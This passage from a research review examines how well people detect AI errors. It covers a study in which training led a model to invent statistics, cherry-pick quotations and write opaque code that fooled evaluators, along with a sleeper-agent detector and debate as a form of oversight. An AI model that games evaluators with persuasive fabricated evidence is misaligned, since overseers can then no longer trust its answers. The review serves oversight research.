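In the first setting, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. Roughly half of the model's answers to these two-choice questions were right, so someone who accepted every answer would have been wrong only about half the time. The evaluators must therefore have rejected many right answers as well as accepting wrong ones.

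Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after the model's training than before it, so the increase was not due to a few careless people. Nor did evaluators put in less effort. The readers used their full time with both versions, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, 558 seconds instead of 540.

Wen and colleagues compared individual answers from before and after training. Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves, for example by favouring one option at the start and the other at the end. After training, the arguments were more consistent and the invented evidence was more convincing. In one case the model made up statistics, and an evaluator cited them as the reason for agreeing. It also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, which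 could mislead even evaluators who looked them up.

The programs became harder to read, so evaluators relied more on running tests. Some faulty programs passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator had written. In one example, the trained model's program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, compared with 58.3% for the untrained model's program. Yet only the untrained model's program failed any of the evaluator's own tests.

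On the reading questions, training raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 24 points. That is as large as the difference in detection between minor and major planted errors in the experiment by Nahar and colleagues. Natural errors can therefore vary as much in difficulty as errors that researchers deliberately make easy or hard, even when they come from the same model before and after training.

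Wen and colleagues also tested an automated detector that reads a model's internal activity, to see whether its success on planted errors carried over to natural ones. The detector had an AUC of 0.993 on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write faulty programs whenever a certain cue appeared. On the natural errors of the model that Wen's team had trained, it did little better than chance. One possible reason is that it detected the sleeper agent's response to the cue rather than the faulty code. The test did not involve human evaluators, but people who practise on planted errors could fail in the same way if they learn to spot signs that real mistakes lack.

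### What the model could read during training

Wen and colleagues presented the model errors in their study as an unintended result of standard training. Researchers who had hoped to build on the work later examined its code, re-ran part of the training and published a critique of this claim.

The critics found that the model had seen only the beginning of each story during its training on the reading questions. The code cut the text off after 482 tokens (words or pieces of words), although the passages averaged about 5,000. The critics had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened texts, and it judged that 86% to 89% of the questions could not be answered from the shortened ones. The automated scorer did not see the story at all, so it could not check an answer against the text. Under these conditions, the model could learn to defend a guess but not to answer correctly. In the critics' own run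 of the original code, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

The critics then fixed one of the three settings, the reading questions with the scorer trained on general preferences. They gave the whole story to both the model and the scorer, replaced the model with a newer one that could handle long texts, and had it reason before answering. Originally, the automated score had risen during training while accuracy fell slightly. After the fixes, both rose, and accuracy passed 70%.

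Shortening the stories only partly explained the original pattern. When the critics shortened them again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the score rose. That pattern must therefore also have depended on the older model or on how the researchers had prompted it. The critics did not test these two changes separately.

They also did not rerun the human study, so it is unknown how often evaluators would accept the repaired model's wrong answers. Evaluators might catch more of them if the model no longer invented evidence, or fewer because the questions a better model still gets wrong are likely to be harder for people too.

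The critique applies less strongly to the rise from 29.6% to 47.9% on the programming task than to the reading results. Training truncated roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. But the critics did not test a corrected version of this setup, and wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if these flaws explained most of the effect.

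In a reply published with the critique, the original researchers said the flaws in the scoring were part of the design. They had never instructed the model to deceive anyone or explicitly rewarded it for deception. They withheld the story from the scorer to imitate human raters who don't have time to check a long text. They added that popular training software commonly cuts texts short, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may do the same. They accepted that intention is a matter of degree, but stood by their conclusion.

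Comparing the scorer to hurried raters is reasonable only up to a point, because a rater with three minutes and the story can look up a quotation, which the scorer could never do. The comparison also doesn't explain why the model should see so little of the story. According to the critics, the paper mentioned neither restriction, so its readers could not have judged how standard the training was.

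The human study still shows that evaluators accepted many more wrong answers from the trained model than from the untrained one, even though they had the passages. The critique casts doubt on how often ordinary training would produce a model like this.

The model's errors were natural in the usual sense, because nobody told it to be wrong. But many were guesses by a model that had learned to argue well without having the information it needed, much like the answers about film details in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues. People may catch these errors more or less often than those of an assistant that has read a whole document and misunderstood one paragraph. A catch rate for natural errors is hard to interpret unless the researchers report how the model was trained and what information it had when it answered.

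The model's capability also matters. Wen's team used small models that are now several years old. In the hospital cases studied by Chen and colleagues, the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol reached an acceptable final diagnosis 91.6% of the time. An evaluator who checked only the diagnosis would have accepted all of these cases, but in 35.2% of them the model made at least one decision along the way that could have caused the patient moderate or severe harm.

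## How often the model is wrong

Few detection experiments use an error rate as low as GPT-5.6 Sol's on final diagnoses, because researchers need enough wrong answers to estimate the share that people catch. A participant has to judge 400 answers to see 20 errors at a 5% error rate, compared with 40 answers at a 50% rate.

Adding errors saves time, but it changes how a sensible evaluator should behave. A slight doubt is reason enough to reject an answer when half of the model's answers are wrong, but the same doubt is probably a false alarm when only one in twenty is. Evaluators in two experiments can therefore catch very different shares of the errors even when they are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

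### The best threshold

Suppose an evaluator expects a share p of the answers to be wrong. Accepting a wrong answer (a miss) costs them M, and rejecting a right one costs them F. Reading an answer gives them an impression, x, of how right it seems. On average, accepting it costs M times the probability that it is wrong, and rejecting it costs F times the probability that it is right. They should reject it when accepting would cost more:

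P(wrong given x) × M > P(right given x) × F

By Bayes' rule, the odds that the answer is wrong equal the odds before reading it, p/(1 − p), multiplied by a likelihood ratio, L. This ratio is how many times more common the impression x is among wrong answers than among right ones. Substituting these odds and rearranging gives the rule:

reject when L > ((1 − p)/p) × (F/M)

If the model is wrong 5% of the time, its right answers outnumber its wrong ones 19 to 1. Suppose accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one. Then rejecting an answer because of the impression it gives makes sense only if wrong answers are more than 19 times as likely as right ones to give that impression.

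In the bell-curve model used earlier to separate discrimination from the threshold, L is e^(−d′x), and the rule becomes a cut-off on x:

c = −(1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (F/M)]

catch rate = Φ(c + d′/2)

false rejection rate = Φ(c − d′/2)

For example, if an evaluator has a d-prime of 1, expects 25% of answers to be wrong and considers both mistakes equally bad, L has to exceed 3 for them to reject an answer. Since ln 3 is 1.10, c is −1.10. The catch rate is Φ(−0.60), or 27%, and the false rejection rate is Φ(−1.60), or 5.5%. The table shows the results for other expectations and for evaluators who consider one mistake worse than the other.

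| Share expected to be wrong | Cost of a miss, relative to a false rejection | L needed to reject | Catch rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Equal | 1 | 69% | 31% |
| 25% | Equal | 3 | 27% | 5.5% |
| 5% | Equal | 19 | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 5% | 10 times | 1.9 | 44% | 13% |
| 5% | 19 times | 1 | 69% | 31% |

The AUC is 0.76 in every row because only the threshold changes. The evaluator in the third row uses the threshold that maximizes their accuracy, but misses more than 99% of the errors. Their accuracy is 95.01%, compared with 95% for someone who accepts everything without reading it.

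Raising the penalty for misses restores the catch rate, but it also makes the evaluator reject more right answers. In the last row, out of 1,000 answers, the evaluator catches 35 of the 50 wrong ones and rejects 293 of the 950 right ones.

When people are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, the best threshold moves even further towards acceptance. In the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, the people who read GPT-3.5's usual explanations had a d-prime of about 0.32. If a quarter of the answers are wrong, and accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, someone with that d-prime who follows the best rule catches about one error in 2,000. People may therefore catch very few errors because they know that their doubts are unreliable. This rule assumes that they can only accept or reject. Someone who can also look up the correct answer may have good reason to do so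 even when they don't doubt the model's answer enough to reject it.

### Rare targets in visual search

Psychologists have studied a similar problem for two decades by asking people to look for rare objects in pictures, such as weapons in X-rays of luggage. People miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In the best-known demonstration, by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in 2005, people missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one and 30% when only 1% of displays did (reported in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*).

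The threshold rule predicts that people will miss more targets when targets are rare, so the rise in misses may not be carelessness. The size of the predicted rise depends on how often people reported absent targets. Suppose that when half the displays contained targets, people reported absent ones 7% of the time, the same as their miss rate. Their d-prime would then be about 2.95, and at a prevalence of 1% the best rule would miss 53% of the targets. If they had reported absent targets only 1% of the time, d-prime would be 3.80 and the best rule would miss 24%. People actually missed 30%, which lies between the two, so we cannot tell from miss rates alone whether they moved their threshold too far or not far enough.

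Later work supports the idea that prevalence shifts the threshold but has little effect on discrimination. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared rare targets, which appeared in 1% to 30% of displays, with targets that appeared in 40% to 60%. People needed much more evidence to report a rare target, and the threshold differed by an average of 1.8 standard deviations. The average difference in d-prime, which measures discrimination, was 0.13 standard deviations and not statistically significant. The threshold moved further when the gap in prevalence was larger, and professionals such as radiologists did not differ reliably from novices.

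The direction of the shift is much more certain than its size, and the figure of 1.8 is probably too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when journals prefer striking results, and more than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons lacked the data the researchers needed.

Some kinds of target can be far rarer than targets in general. In a study of players who searched for 78 illegal items, 30 of them each appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Players found these only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. The paper on the study, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), reports that detection rose with the logarithm of an item's frequency. People could miss a language model's rarest errors in the same way. If a model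 often gets dates slightly wrong but almost never invents a court case, its users may learn to watch for wrong dates and miss the invented case.

Kunar and colleagues tested whether feedback can move the threshold back. They trained 60 people without medical experience to recognise simple cancers in mammograms, then showed them 500 images, of which 20 contained a cancer. After each block, one group read a false message that they were missing about 40% of the cancers while most people missed 20%. This group then missed fewer cancers than a group without feedback, but they also raised more false alarms, and d-prime did not differ significantly between groups. Another group, which read that they were doing better than average, performed much like the group without feedback.

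A false report of many misses could work by making people expect more cancers or care more about missing one. Either change has the same effect in the formula. In another of the experiments, stressing the task's medical importance was enough to reduce misses, which fits the second explanation.

Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a rival account in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had 60 people search for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of displays. Someone whose attention has drifted may answer "absent" by default, which reduces both correct detections and false alarms. Part of the lapse would then show up in the formulas as a change of threshold. An evaluator who has read 50 good answers in a row might likewise accept the next one without weighing any evidence.

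### True, stated and experienced error rates

The p in the rule is the error rate participants expect, which may be far from the true one. Researchers set the true rate when they choose the answers. They can also tell participants a rate, accurately or not, and can let them learn the rate from experience by revealing after each trial whether the answer was right. Participants given neither a stated rate nor feedback rely on what they already believe about AI and on the errors they notice.

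The errors evaluators notice are a poor guide to how often the model is wrong. If the true error rate is 25%, an evaluator with a d-prime of 1 who initially expects that rate will reject 27% of the wrong answers and 5.5% of the right ones, or 11% of all answers. If they treat their rejections as a count of the model's errors, they will conclude that the error rate is 11%. If they then adopt the best decision rule for that rate, they will catch only about 6% of the wrong answers, down from 27%.

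People in search experiments do not seem to gradually become more accepting in this way. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, had people look for a letter T among Ls in blocks where 80% or 20% of the displays contained one. The 106 people who got feedback on every trial missed more targets when targets were rare. Among 98 others who got no feedback, rarity had no reliable effect on misses but increased false alarms. Cox suggests that people who seldom find a target and get no feedback begin to suspect that they are missing some.

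*How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin lesions, also found that people became more reluctant to report a target when targets were rare, but only if they received feedback, and that this reluctance carried over into the next block. In experiments on fake identity documents, *You shall not pass* crossed three levels of feedback with three levels of rarity, and the results again pointed to a shift in people's threshold for reporting a target. Caruso and colleagues warn that laboratory studies with constant feedback may exaggerate the low-prevalence effect, because many real searchers rarely learn whether they were right.

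Experiments with AI advisers can test the rule more directly, since it predicts that people will reject more advice from an adviser they believe is less accurate. In *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026) asked 94 people whether two photographs showed the same person. The participants believed their advice came from three systems, one 95% accurate, one 70% accurate and one of unknown accuracy. It all came from a single system that was right about 93% of the time, so only the stated accuracy varied.

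Participants did somewhat worse with the 70% label than with the 95% label when the advice was right, and somewhat better when it was wrong, as the rule predicts. The interaction was statistically significant, but neither difference was significant on its own after correction for multiple comparisons. Only 14 of the 192 pairs came with wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on catching errors.

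People's experience with an adviser also seems to affect how much they rely on it. Kokje and colleagues describe an experiment by Carragher and Hancock in which participants relied more on the more accurate of two face-matching systems, even though they weren't told how accurate either was. In another experiment, by Fysh and Bindemann, people first completed a round in which all the advice was right and they received feedback on their own performance. They then relied on the advice more and made more errors when some of it was wrong. By the rule's standard, their increased reliance was a reasonable response to the evidence, and it led to more errors because the researchers had changed the error rate.

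In *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026), the quality of participants' moves dropped sharply when the AI's error rate rose partway through a task, then partly recovered. The recovery suggests that people can revise their expectations of the AI, but slowly enough that they make many mistakes first.

The same study used an art task with 19 correct and five misleading pieces of advice. On the misleading trials, accuracy fell from 51% to 34%. But participants who did better on those trials tended to do worse on the other 19 (correlation −0.42). Some participants who seemed good at resisting bad advice may have just been less likely to follow any advice.

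A general warning tells participants that the model can make mistakes without saying how often. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of the people who received such a warning later reported noticing mistakes, compared with 82% of those who did not. Among the people who had noticed mistakes, the average estimate of the error rate was 24.4% with the warning and 20.5% without it, a difference that was not significant. Asking participants for this estimate takes one question and provides the p needed in the formula.

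### How strongly people respond

Even when people know that one system is less reliable than another, they may adjust their reliance too little. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*. They showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed, and then a summary of the results. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. The bidding procedure gave them an incentive to bid what the chance was worth to them.

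The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents. If participants had expected the tool to succeed as often for them as in the demonstration, the chance to use it would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Average bids therefore fell by 6 cents, while a full response would have been a fall of 20 cents. However, participants had to write the tool's instructions and might have doubted their ability to do so. The experiment also measured willingness to use the tool, not whether participants noticed its errors. Bids did not differ significantly between failures on easy diagrams and failures on hard ones.

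*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models how a person combines their own evidence with the AI's. It expresses both as log-odds, the logarithm of the odds that a given answer is correct. The person multiplies each by a weight, adds the results, and chooses the answer that the total favours. If one answer was more likely from the start, its initial log-odds are also added, just as the expected error rate enters the threshold rule. The ideal weights depend on how much evidence the person and the AI share, because shared evidence should not count twice.

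Kong and colleagues fitted the model to 2,199 answers from ChatBench, an experiment in which people answered exam questions alone and then again after seeing a response from GPT-4o or the smaller Llama-3.1-8b. They estimate that people gave the AI's evidence about 28% of its ideal weight, so evidence that should count as odds of 10 to 1 counted as less than 2 to 1.

People can also reject a model's answers too often. When people disagreed with GPT-4o, they went with its answer 70% of the time. A simulated rule that used their stated confidence and the model's record on each question followed GPT-4o 92% of the time and raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7%. But this comparison puts participants at a disadvantage, because the rule used the model's accuracy over as many as 50 attempts at the same question, while participants saw only one response. With Llama, the rule did 1.4 points worse than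 the participants, who could read the response and judge its reasoning.

GPT-4o was right 88.4% of the time and Llama 78.7%, but people apparently did not reject more of Llama's answers.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8b |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong | 11.6% | 21.3% |
| Person's final answer right when the AI was wrong | 38% | 33% |
| Person's final answer wrong when the AI was right | 9% | 8% |

The last two rows follow from the counts that Kong and colleagues report. They found no significant difference in how people responded to the two models after controlling for whether the person's first answer and the AI's answer were right. For an evaluator with a d-prime of 1 who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, the optimal catch rate would be 6% at GPT-4o's error rate and 21% at Llama's. Each ChatBench participant was assigned only one of the models, so they couldn't compare the two, and many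 may not have known how good theirs was.

To maximize accuracy, these people should have deferred to GPT-4o more often. If they had relied just as much on a model that was wrong on nine questions out of ten, as in the film studies by Marcoccia and colleagues, they would have seemed far too trusting. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* reports a study with an error rate between these two. Its AI was right 75% of the time, and participants who overrode it were more than twice as likely to add an error as to correct one. Random overrides would have rejected three right answers for every wrong one.

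### The rates that experiments use

The next table shows how widely the model's error rate varies across experiments. The last column gives the catch rate of an evaluator who has a d-prime of 1, treats misses and false alarms as equally bad, knows the error rate, and follows the best decision rule.

| Study | Share of AI answers or advice that was wrong | Catch rate under the best rule |
|---|---|---|
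| Kokje and colleagues, stated accuracy | 7% | 2% |
| ChatBench, GPT-4o | 12% | 6% |
| ChatBench, Llama-3.1-8b | 21% | 21% |
| Biro and colleagues, drafted replies to patients | 22% | 23% |
| Recchia and colleagues | 25% | 27% |
| Steyvers and colleagues, trivia | 37% | 49% |
| Kim and colleagues | 50% | 69% |
| Schemmer and colleagues | about 50% | 69% |
| Wen and colleagues, reading questions | about 50% | 69% |
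| Nahar and colleagues | 67% | 88% |
| Marcoccia and colleagues | about 90% | over 99% |

The last column ranges from 2% to over 99%, even though the evaluator's ability is the same in every row. Participants often did not know the error rate, so the column does not predict what they did. An evaluator who assumed an error rate of 10% in every study would catch 4.5% of the errors in every row, which would be close to ideal in the first rows but far too low in the last.

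A low catch rate can mean that people could not tell right answers from wrong ones, that they expected few errors, or that they did not mind missing some. Calculating d-prime from the rates at which people accepted right and wrong answers separates the first explanation from the other two. Asking people what error rate they expected helps to show whether they expected few errors or did not mind missing some.

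### The adviser that is wrong half the time

Some experiments deliberately set the model's error rate at 50%. They come from research on debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person judges which is right. To test whether debate helps, researchers often compare it with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. In the version that Recchia and colleagues attribute to Michael and colleagues (2023), the adviser is told to argue for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

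When the adviser is right in half the cases and wrong in the other half, a judge who always agrees with it scores 50%, so a higher score can't come from deference alone. The even split also gives the experiment equal statistical power to detect differences in both kinds of case.

One objection to making the model wrong half the time is that it lowers the scores of people whose trust would be sensible in real use. Suppose a judge with a d-prime of 1 has learned from everyday use that a model is wrong 10% of the time. If missing an error is as bad as rejecting a right answer, then at their best threshold they catch 4.5% of errors and reject 0.35% of right answers, and they judge 90% of the model's everyday answers correctly. If they keep that threshold when the model is wrong half the time, their accuracy falls to 52%.

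This can make debate look better than it is. Suppose judges reach 75% accuracy after hearing both sides. Debate then beats the half-wrong adviser by 23 points, but someone who accepted every answer from the ordinary model would score 15 points higher than the judges.

Recchia and colleagues cite work by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and so became less accurate. The experiment required advisers to defend the wrong answer half the time, however capable they were. Outside the experiment, a stronger model would usually be right more often, so agreeing with it more would be reasonable.

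The objection is weaker if the judges have been told that the adviser is wrong half the time, because they can then no longer cite ordinary experience to justify accepting most of what it argues. The design also suits the worry that a capable model might argue for whatever serves its own purposes. A good record on everyday questions would then be weak evidence about the answer at hand, and a judge who relied on that record would be easy to mislead.

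One alternative, which Kenton and colleagues (2024) call open consultancy, lets the adviser choose which answer to defend. The adviser's error rate is then the model's own, and comparing open consultancy with debate shows whether debate improves on simply consulting the model. Recchia and colleagues chose open consultancy to test whether seeing a model's real answer biases people who believe the model is usually right. They told participants that the model was correct most of the time but not always, without giving the exact rate. This arrangement produces fewer wrong answers, so if the model is right three times in four, an experiment needs twice as many trials to collect the same number of errors as a design in which half the answers are wrong.

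## Which questions are asked, and of whom

A person who already knows some of the answers can outscore a model without being able to judge anything it writes, by answering the questions they know and copying the model on the rest. How much people seem to gain from working with a model can therefore depend on what they knew beforehand. Two similar experiments, in which people questioned a chatbot freely and then chose an answer, gave opposite results, and differences in prior knowledge may explain much of the contrast.

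### A gain of 18 points

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) is about how people can supervise a model that is better at a task than they are. It follows Ajeya Cotra's sandwiching proposal, which requires a model that does better than the participants but worse than experts. Participants try to get reliable answers from the model without expert help, and the researchers then check their answers against the experts'.

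The first task used four-option exam questions from the MMLU collection, which Steyvers and colleagues also used. In the second task, participants had five minutes to answer a four-option question about a story of around 5,000 words, which would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read.

Five people worked on each task. They first answered 100 questions with the help of a chatbot built by Anthropic, then 100 different questions without it. They could ask the chatbot anything, and could reset the conversation so that it no longer had access to its earlier answers. After each question, they saw the correct answer.

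| | Exam questions | Timed stories |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

People using the model beat the model alone by about 18 points on both tasks. They still beat it by about 10 points when the model reasoned step by step 20 times and the researchers used the reasoning that an automated scorer rated highest.

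Participants' notes suggest that on the exam questions, they learned to trust the model's facts more than its arithmetic or its long chains of reasoning. Some checked whether its answers were consistent by asking it if each option was true or false, resetting the conversation each time. On the stories, they asked the model for a quotation that contained the answer, then searched the text for that quotation.

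The table includes only four of the five people in each group. The fifth scored so high without the model (84% on the exam questions, 89% on the stories) that they did not fit the sandwiching design. Bowman and colleagues call this a "real but unavoidable selection effect". With the fifth person included, unaided accuracy on the exam questions would have been 62.6%. Someone who scores 84% alone has little to gain from a model that scores 57%, so leaving such people out probably makes the average gain look larger.

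Participants were also sure of some wrong answers. When the researchers pooled the four participants' answers, the pooled answers had the highest possible confidence on 84 of the 100 exam questions, but 19% of those answers were wrong.

### A loss of four points

Recchia and colleagues wanted to reduce the role of participants' own knowledge, so they chose subjects that most people know little about: contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. In Study 1, 192 people recruited through Prolific each answered four two-option questions, one per subject. They first estimated how likely each option was to be right, then talked with GPT-3.5, then gave their final estimates. The instructions recommended the methods that had seemed to help Bowman's participants.

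Before the experiment, the researchers asked the model every question and recorded its answer, which they call its guess. The guess was correct on exactly three quarters of the questions in each subject, so participants could not gain by trusting the model more in one subject than in another. Each participant got three questions with a correct guess and one with a wrong guess.

Working alone, participants were right 55% of the time, little better than a coin toss. After talking with the model, they were right 71% of the time, significantly less than the 75% they would have scored by copying its guesses.

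Even so, participants could tell right guesses from wrong ones to some extent. When the guess was wrong, they gave the right answer 72 times out of 192, or 37.5%. Their overall accuracy implies that when the guess was right, they gave the right answer about 82% of the time. They corrected 72 wrong guesses but abandoned about 103 right ones, a net loss of 31 answers out of 768, or four percentage points.

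If we count abandoning the guess as a rejection, these rates give a d-prime of about 0.6. When a model is right 75% of the time, someone with that d-prime who uses the best possible threshold will be right 75.3% of the time. These participants therefore had almost no chance of clearly beating the model by accepting or rejecting its guesses, and could easily do worse by overruling it too often.

Participants' confidence in the guess also depended on whether it was right, rising by an average of 1.51 in log-odds for right guesses and 0.80 for wrong ones. Someone who started at 50% would end up 82% confident in a right guess and 69% confident in a wrong one.

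Only some of the 72 corrections involved detecting an error. In 20, GPT-3.5 supported the right option during the conversation, so the participant could be right by agreeing with it. In another 40, participants drew contradictory statements from the model, worked out the answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. The other 12 were mostly slips or conversations that produced no useful information. Counting only the 40 gives a catch rate of 21%.

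The model's inconsistency could also have made participants lose right answers. The model abandoned about 10% of its wrong guesses in these conversations. If it abandoned right guesses equally often, that could account for nearly 60 of the 103 right answers that participants lost, although it may well have abandoned right guesses less often. The scoring also counted a final estimate of exactly 50% as wrong, even though someone forced to choose would have been right about half the time.

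Before the conversation, half the participants also read two arguments written by the model, one for each option. They were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the planned tests found no significant overall benefit. An exploratory analysis found that reading both arguments made people more accurate when the guess was wrong, without a matching loss of accuracy when it was right. If the whole four-point difference came from the quarter of questions with wrong guesses, the gain on those questions would be about 16 points.

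This is promising, but the arguments may have helped mainly by making people trust the model less in general. Participants who read them moved towards the guess by 1.07 in log-odds, compared with 1.60 for the others. The arguments did not significantly change how much further people moved towards right guesses than towards wrong ones. A general loss of trust can raise the catch rate without lowering accuracy on right guesses, as long as people's confidence in those guesses stays above 50%.

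### Answering what one knows and copying the rest

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts to find out why Bowman's participants had done so much better. On the exam questions, people who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, and people who answered incorrectly had sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest when people had sent no messages, and lower when they had reset the conversation at least once. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8 messages.

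Recchia and colleagues suggest that a simpler strategy than questioning the model probably contributed to the gain: people answered the question themselves if they knew the answer, and otherwise deferred to the model. If questioning exposed the model's errors, one might expect longer conversations to end better.

A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the entire gain on the exam questions. Suppose a participant knows a share k of the answers and guesses among the four options on the rest. Their accuracy alone is then:

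k + (1 − k)/4

Setting this equal to 57.2% gives a k of about 43%. If the participant now copies the model on the other 57% of the questions, and the model is right on a share m of those, their accuracy becomes:

k + (1 − k) × m

When m is 57.2%, the result is 75.6%, almost exactly the 75.4% that Bowman's participants scored. The gain over the model alone is k × (1 − m), the share of questions that the person knows and the model gets wrong. The table applies the same calculation to the stories and to Recchia's Study 1, where the questions had two options, so a guess was right half the time.

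| | Exam questions | Timed stories | Law, medicine and Lojban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers people knew (k) | 43% | 31% | 10% |
| Model alone (m) | 57.2% | 59.2% | 75% |
| Predicted gain over the model | 18.4 points | 12.8 points | 2.5 points |
| Observed gain over the model | 18.2 points | 17.6 points | −4 points |

The results on the exam questions and in Study 1 differ by 22 points, and this calculation predicts 16 of those points from what people and models knew at the start. It also shows why Recchia and colleagues expect the advantage to shrink. If a newer model answered 95% of the exam questions correctly, the same participants would gain only about two points by using what they know.

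However, the calculation shows only that the strategy could have produced the gain. It assumes that the model is equally accurate whether or not people know the answer, but questions that people can't answer are often harder for models too. If the model was right on only half of the questions participants didn't know, the strategy would have yielded 71.5%, and participants would have needed another way to gain the remaining four points, such as cross-examining the model.

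The message counts are also weaker evidence than they seem, because people send more messages when a question is hard. Suppose participants send two messages per easy question and get 85% of those questions right. On hard questions they send seven messages each and get 60% right, but would have got only 45% right by accepting the model's first answer. Longer conversations would then be associated with lower accuracy, even though they raised accuracy on hard questions by 15 points. Researchers could separate the effect of conversation length from that of question difficulty by limiting some participants, chosen at random, to one message per question.

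The strategy explains the results on the stories less well. Participants who answered correctly and those who answered incorrectly both sent about 4.5 messages on average. Recchia and colleagues note that answering from one's own knowledge would not have been useful, because participants didn't have time to read the whole story. The calculation above therefore overestimates how well the strategy would work, since it assumes that participants could find as many answers on their own while also using the chatbot, and its result is still five points too low. Some of the gain may have come from searching the story for a quotation, which is a real check. Participants gave about 400 answers but to only 100 questions, so part of the five-point gap could also be chance.

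Stronger evidence would come from questions that the person and the model each get wrong alone but that the person gets right after talking with the model. Neither the person's prior knowledge nor copying the model's usual answer can explain those successes. Bowman's participants answered different questions with and without the model, so their results can't show how often this happened.

People who already know the answer can still catch real errors. A lawyer who knows a statute can protect a client by rejecting a chatbot's wrong account of it, and an experiment that excludes such knowledge will underestimate how well professionals check answers in their own field. But Bowman's team and Recchia's team both wanted to learn how people could supervise models that know more than they do, and a result that depends on people knowing what the model doesn't is poor evidence about that.

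### Twenty minutes of research

Participants in Study 1 could consult only the model. In Study 2, Recchia and colleagues gave people time and access to the web. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, each of whom answered 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, and GPT-4 answered 36 of them correctly.

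For each question, participants estimated the probability of each option, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and estimated again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without AI, and gave a final estimate. Some questions were easy to research. One asked for the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*, both of which are in online dictionaries. The researchers had disguised the law and surgery questions by adding irrelevant details and rewording them, so that participants could not find the originals with a search engine.

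Half the participants also received six research questions, written by GPT-4, to guide them. This group was right 73% of the time and the other group 74%, which is not a significant difference. Someone who always agreed with GPT-4 would have been right 75% of the time, and neither group beat that. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a helpful direction.

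More worryingly, participants were on average more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers after their research than before it. Their confidence in right answers rose more, so the research still helped them tell right answers from wrong ones.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs. Several participants wrote that they had become surer of the model's answer because they had found nothing against it. One reasoned that since AI is right more often than not, they had to lean towards its answer.

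Finding no contradiction is some evidence for an answer, but careful reasoning should not make people more confident in wrong answers on average. Suppose a search finds apparent support for 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and someone starts with 75% confidence. Their confidence should rise to 80% if they find support and fall to 60% if they don't. Over many wrong answers, their average confidence will then fall to 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 60% = 72%. But if they stay at 75% when they find no support, this average will rise to 78%. Both the ratings and the participants' explanations match this failure to lower confidence.

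However, the wrong answers came from only 12 questions, and these were not typical. Much of GPT-4's training text came from the web, so the questions it got wrong may also have been ones on which web pages were misleading. Someone who weighed those pages sensibly could then have become more confident in a wrong answer.

A small additional group of ten people researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers, and they were right 73% of the time. If they did equally well on the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, research alone would usually have led them away from its answers. Two members of this group scored 89.6% and 87.5%, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the model's answers. But two others scored 50% and 58%, and the study did not assign people to this group at random. To test whether seeing the answer first distorts research, an experiment would need to randomly assign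 a much larger group to work without it and compare the two groups on the questions that the model gets wrong.

### Hard to answer or hard to check

Recchia's participants could not answer most of the questions alone, but errors can be easy to catch even when a question is hard to answer. Few people can quickly unscramble "ngiotuq", but anyone who is offered "quoting" can check the letters. Conversely, someone may have a plausible idea of the largest city within 98 km of Altea, in Spain, but would need a map and population figures to check it.

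These examples come from *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024), a *Nature* paper on models released between 2020 and 2023. The researchers tested 32 models, up to GPT-4, on additions, anagrams, geography, science and practical tasks such as reformatting data. They gave each question a difficulty score from 0 to 100, using a survey to estimate how likely people think an average person is to get it wrong.

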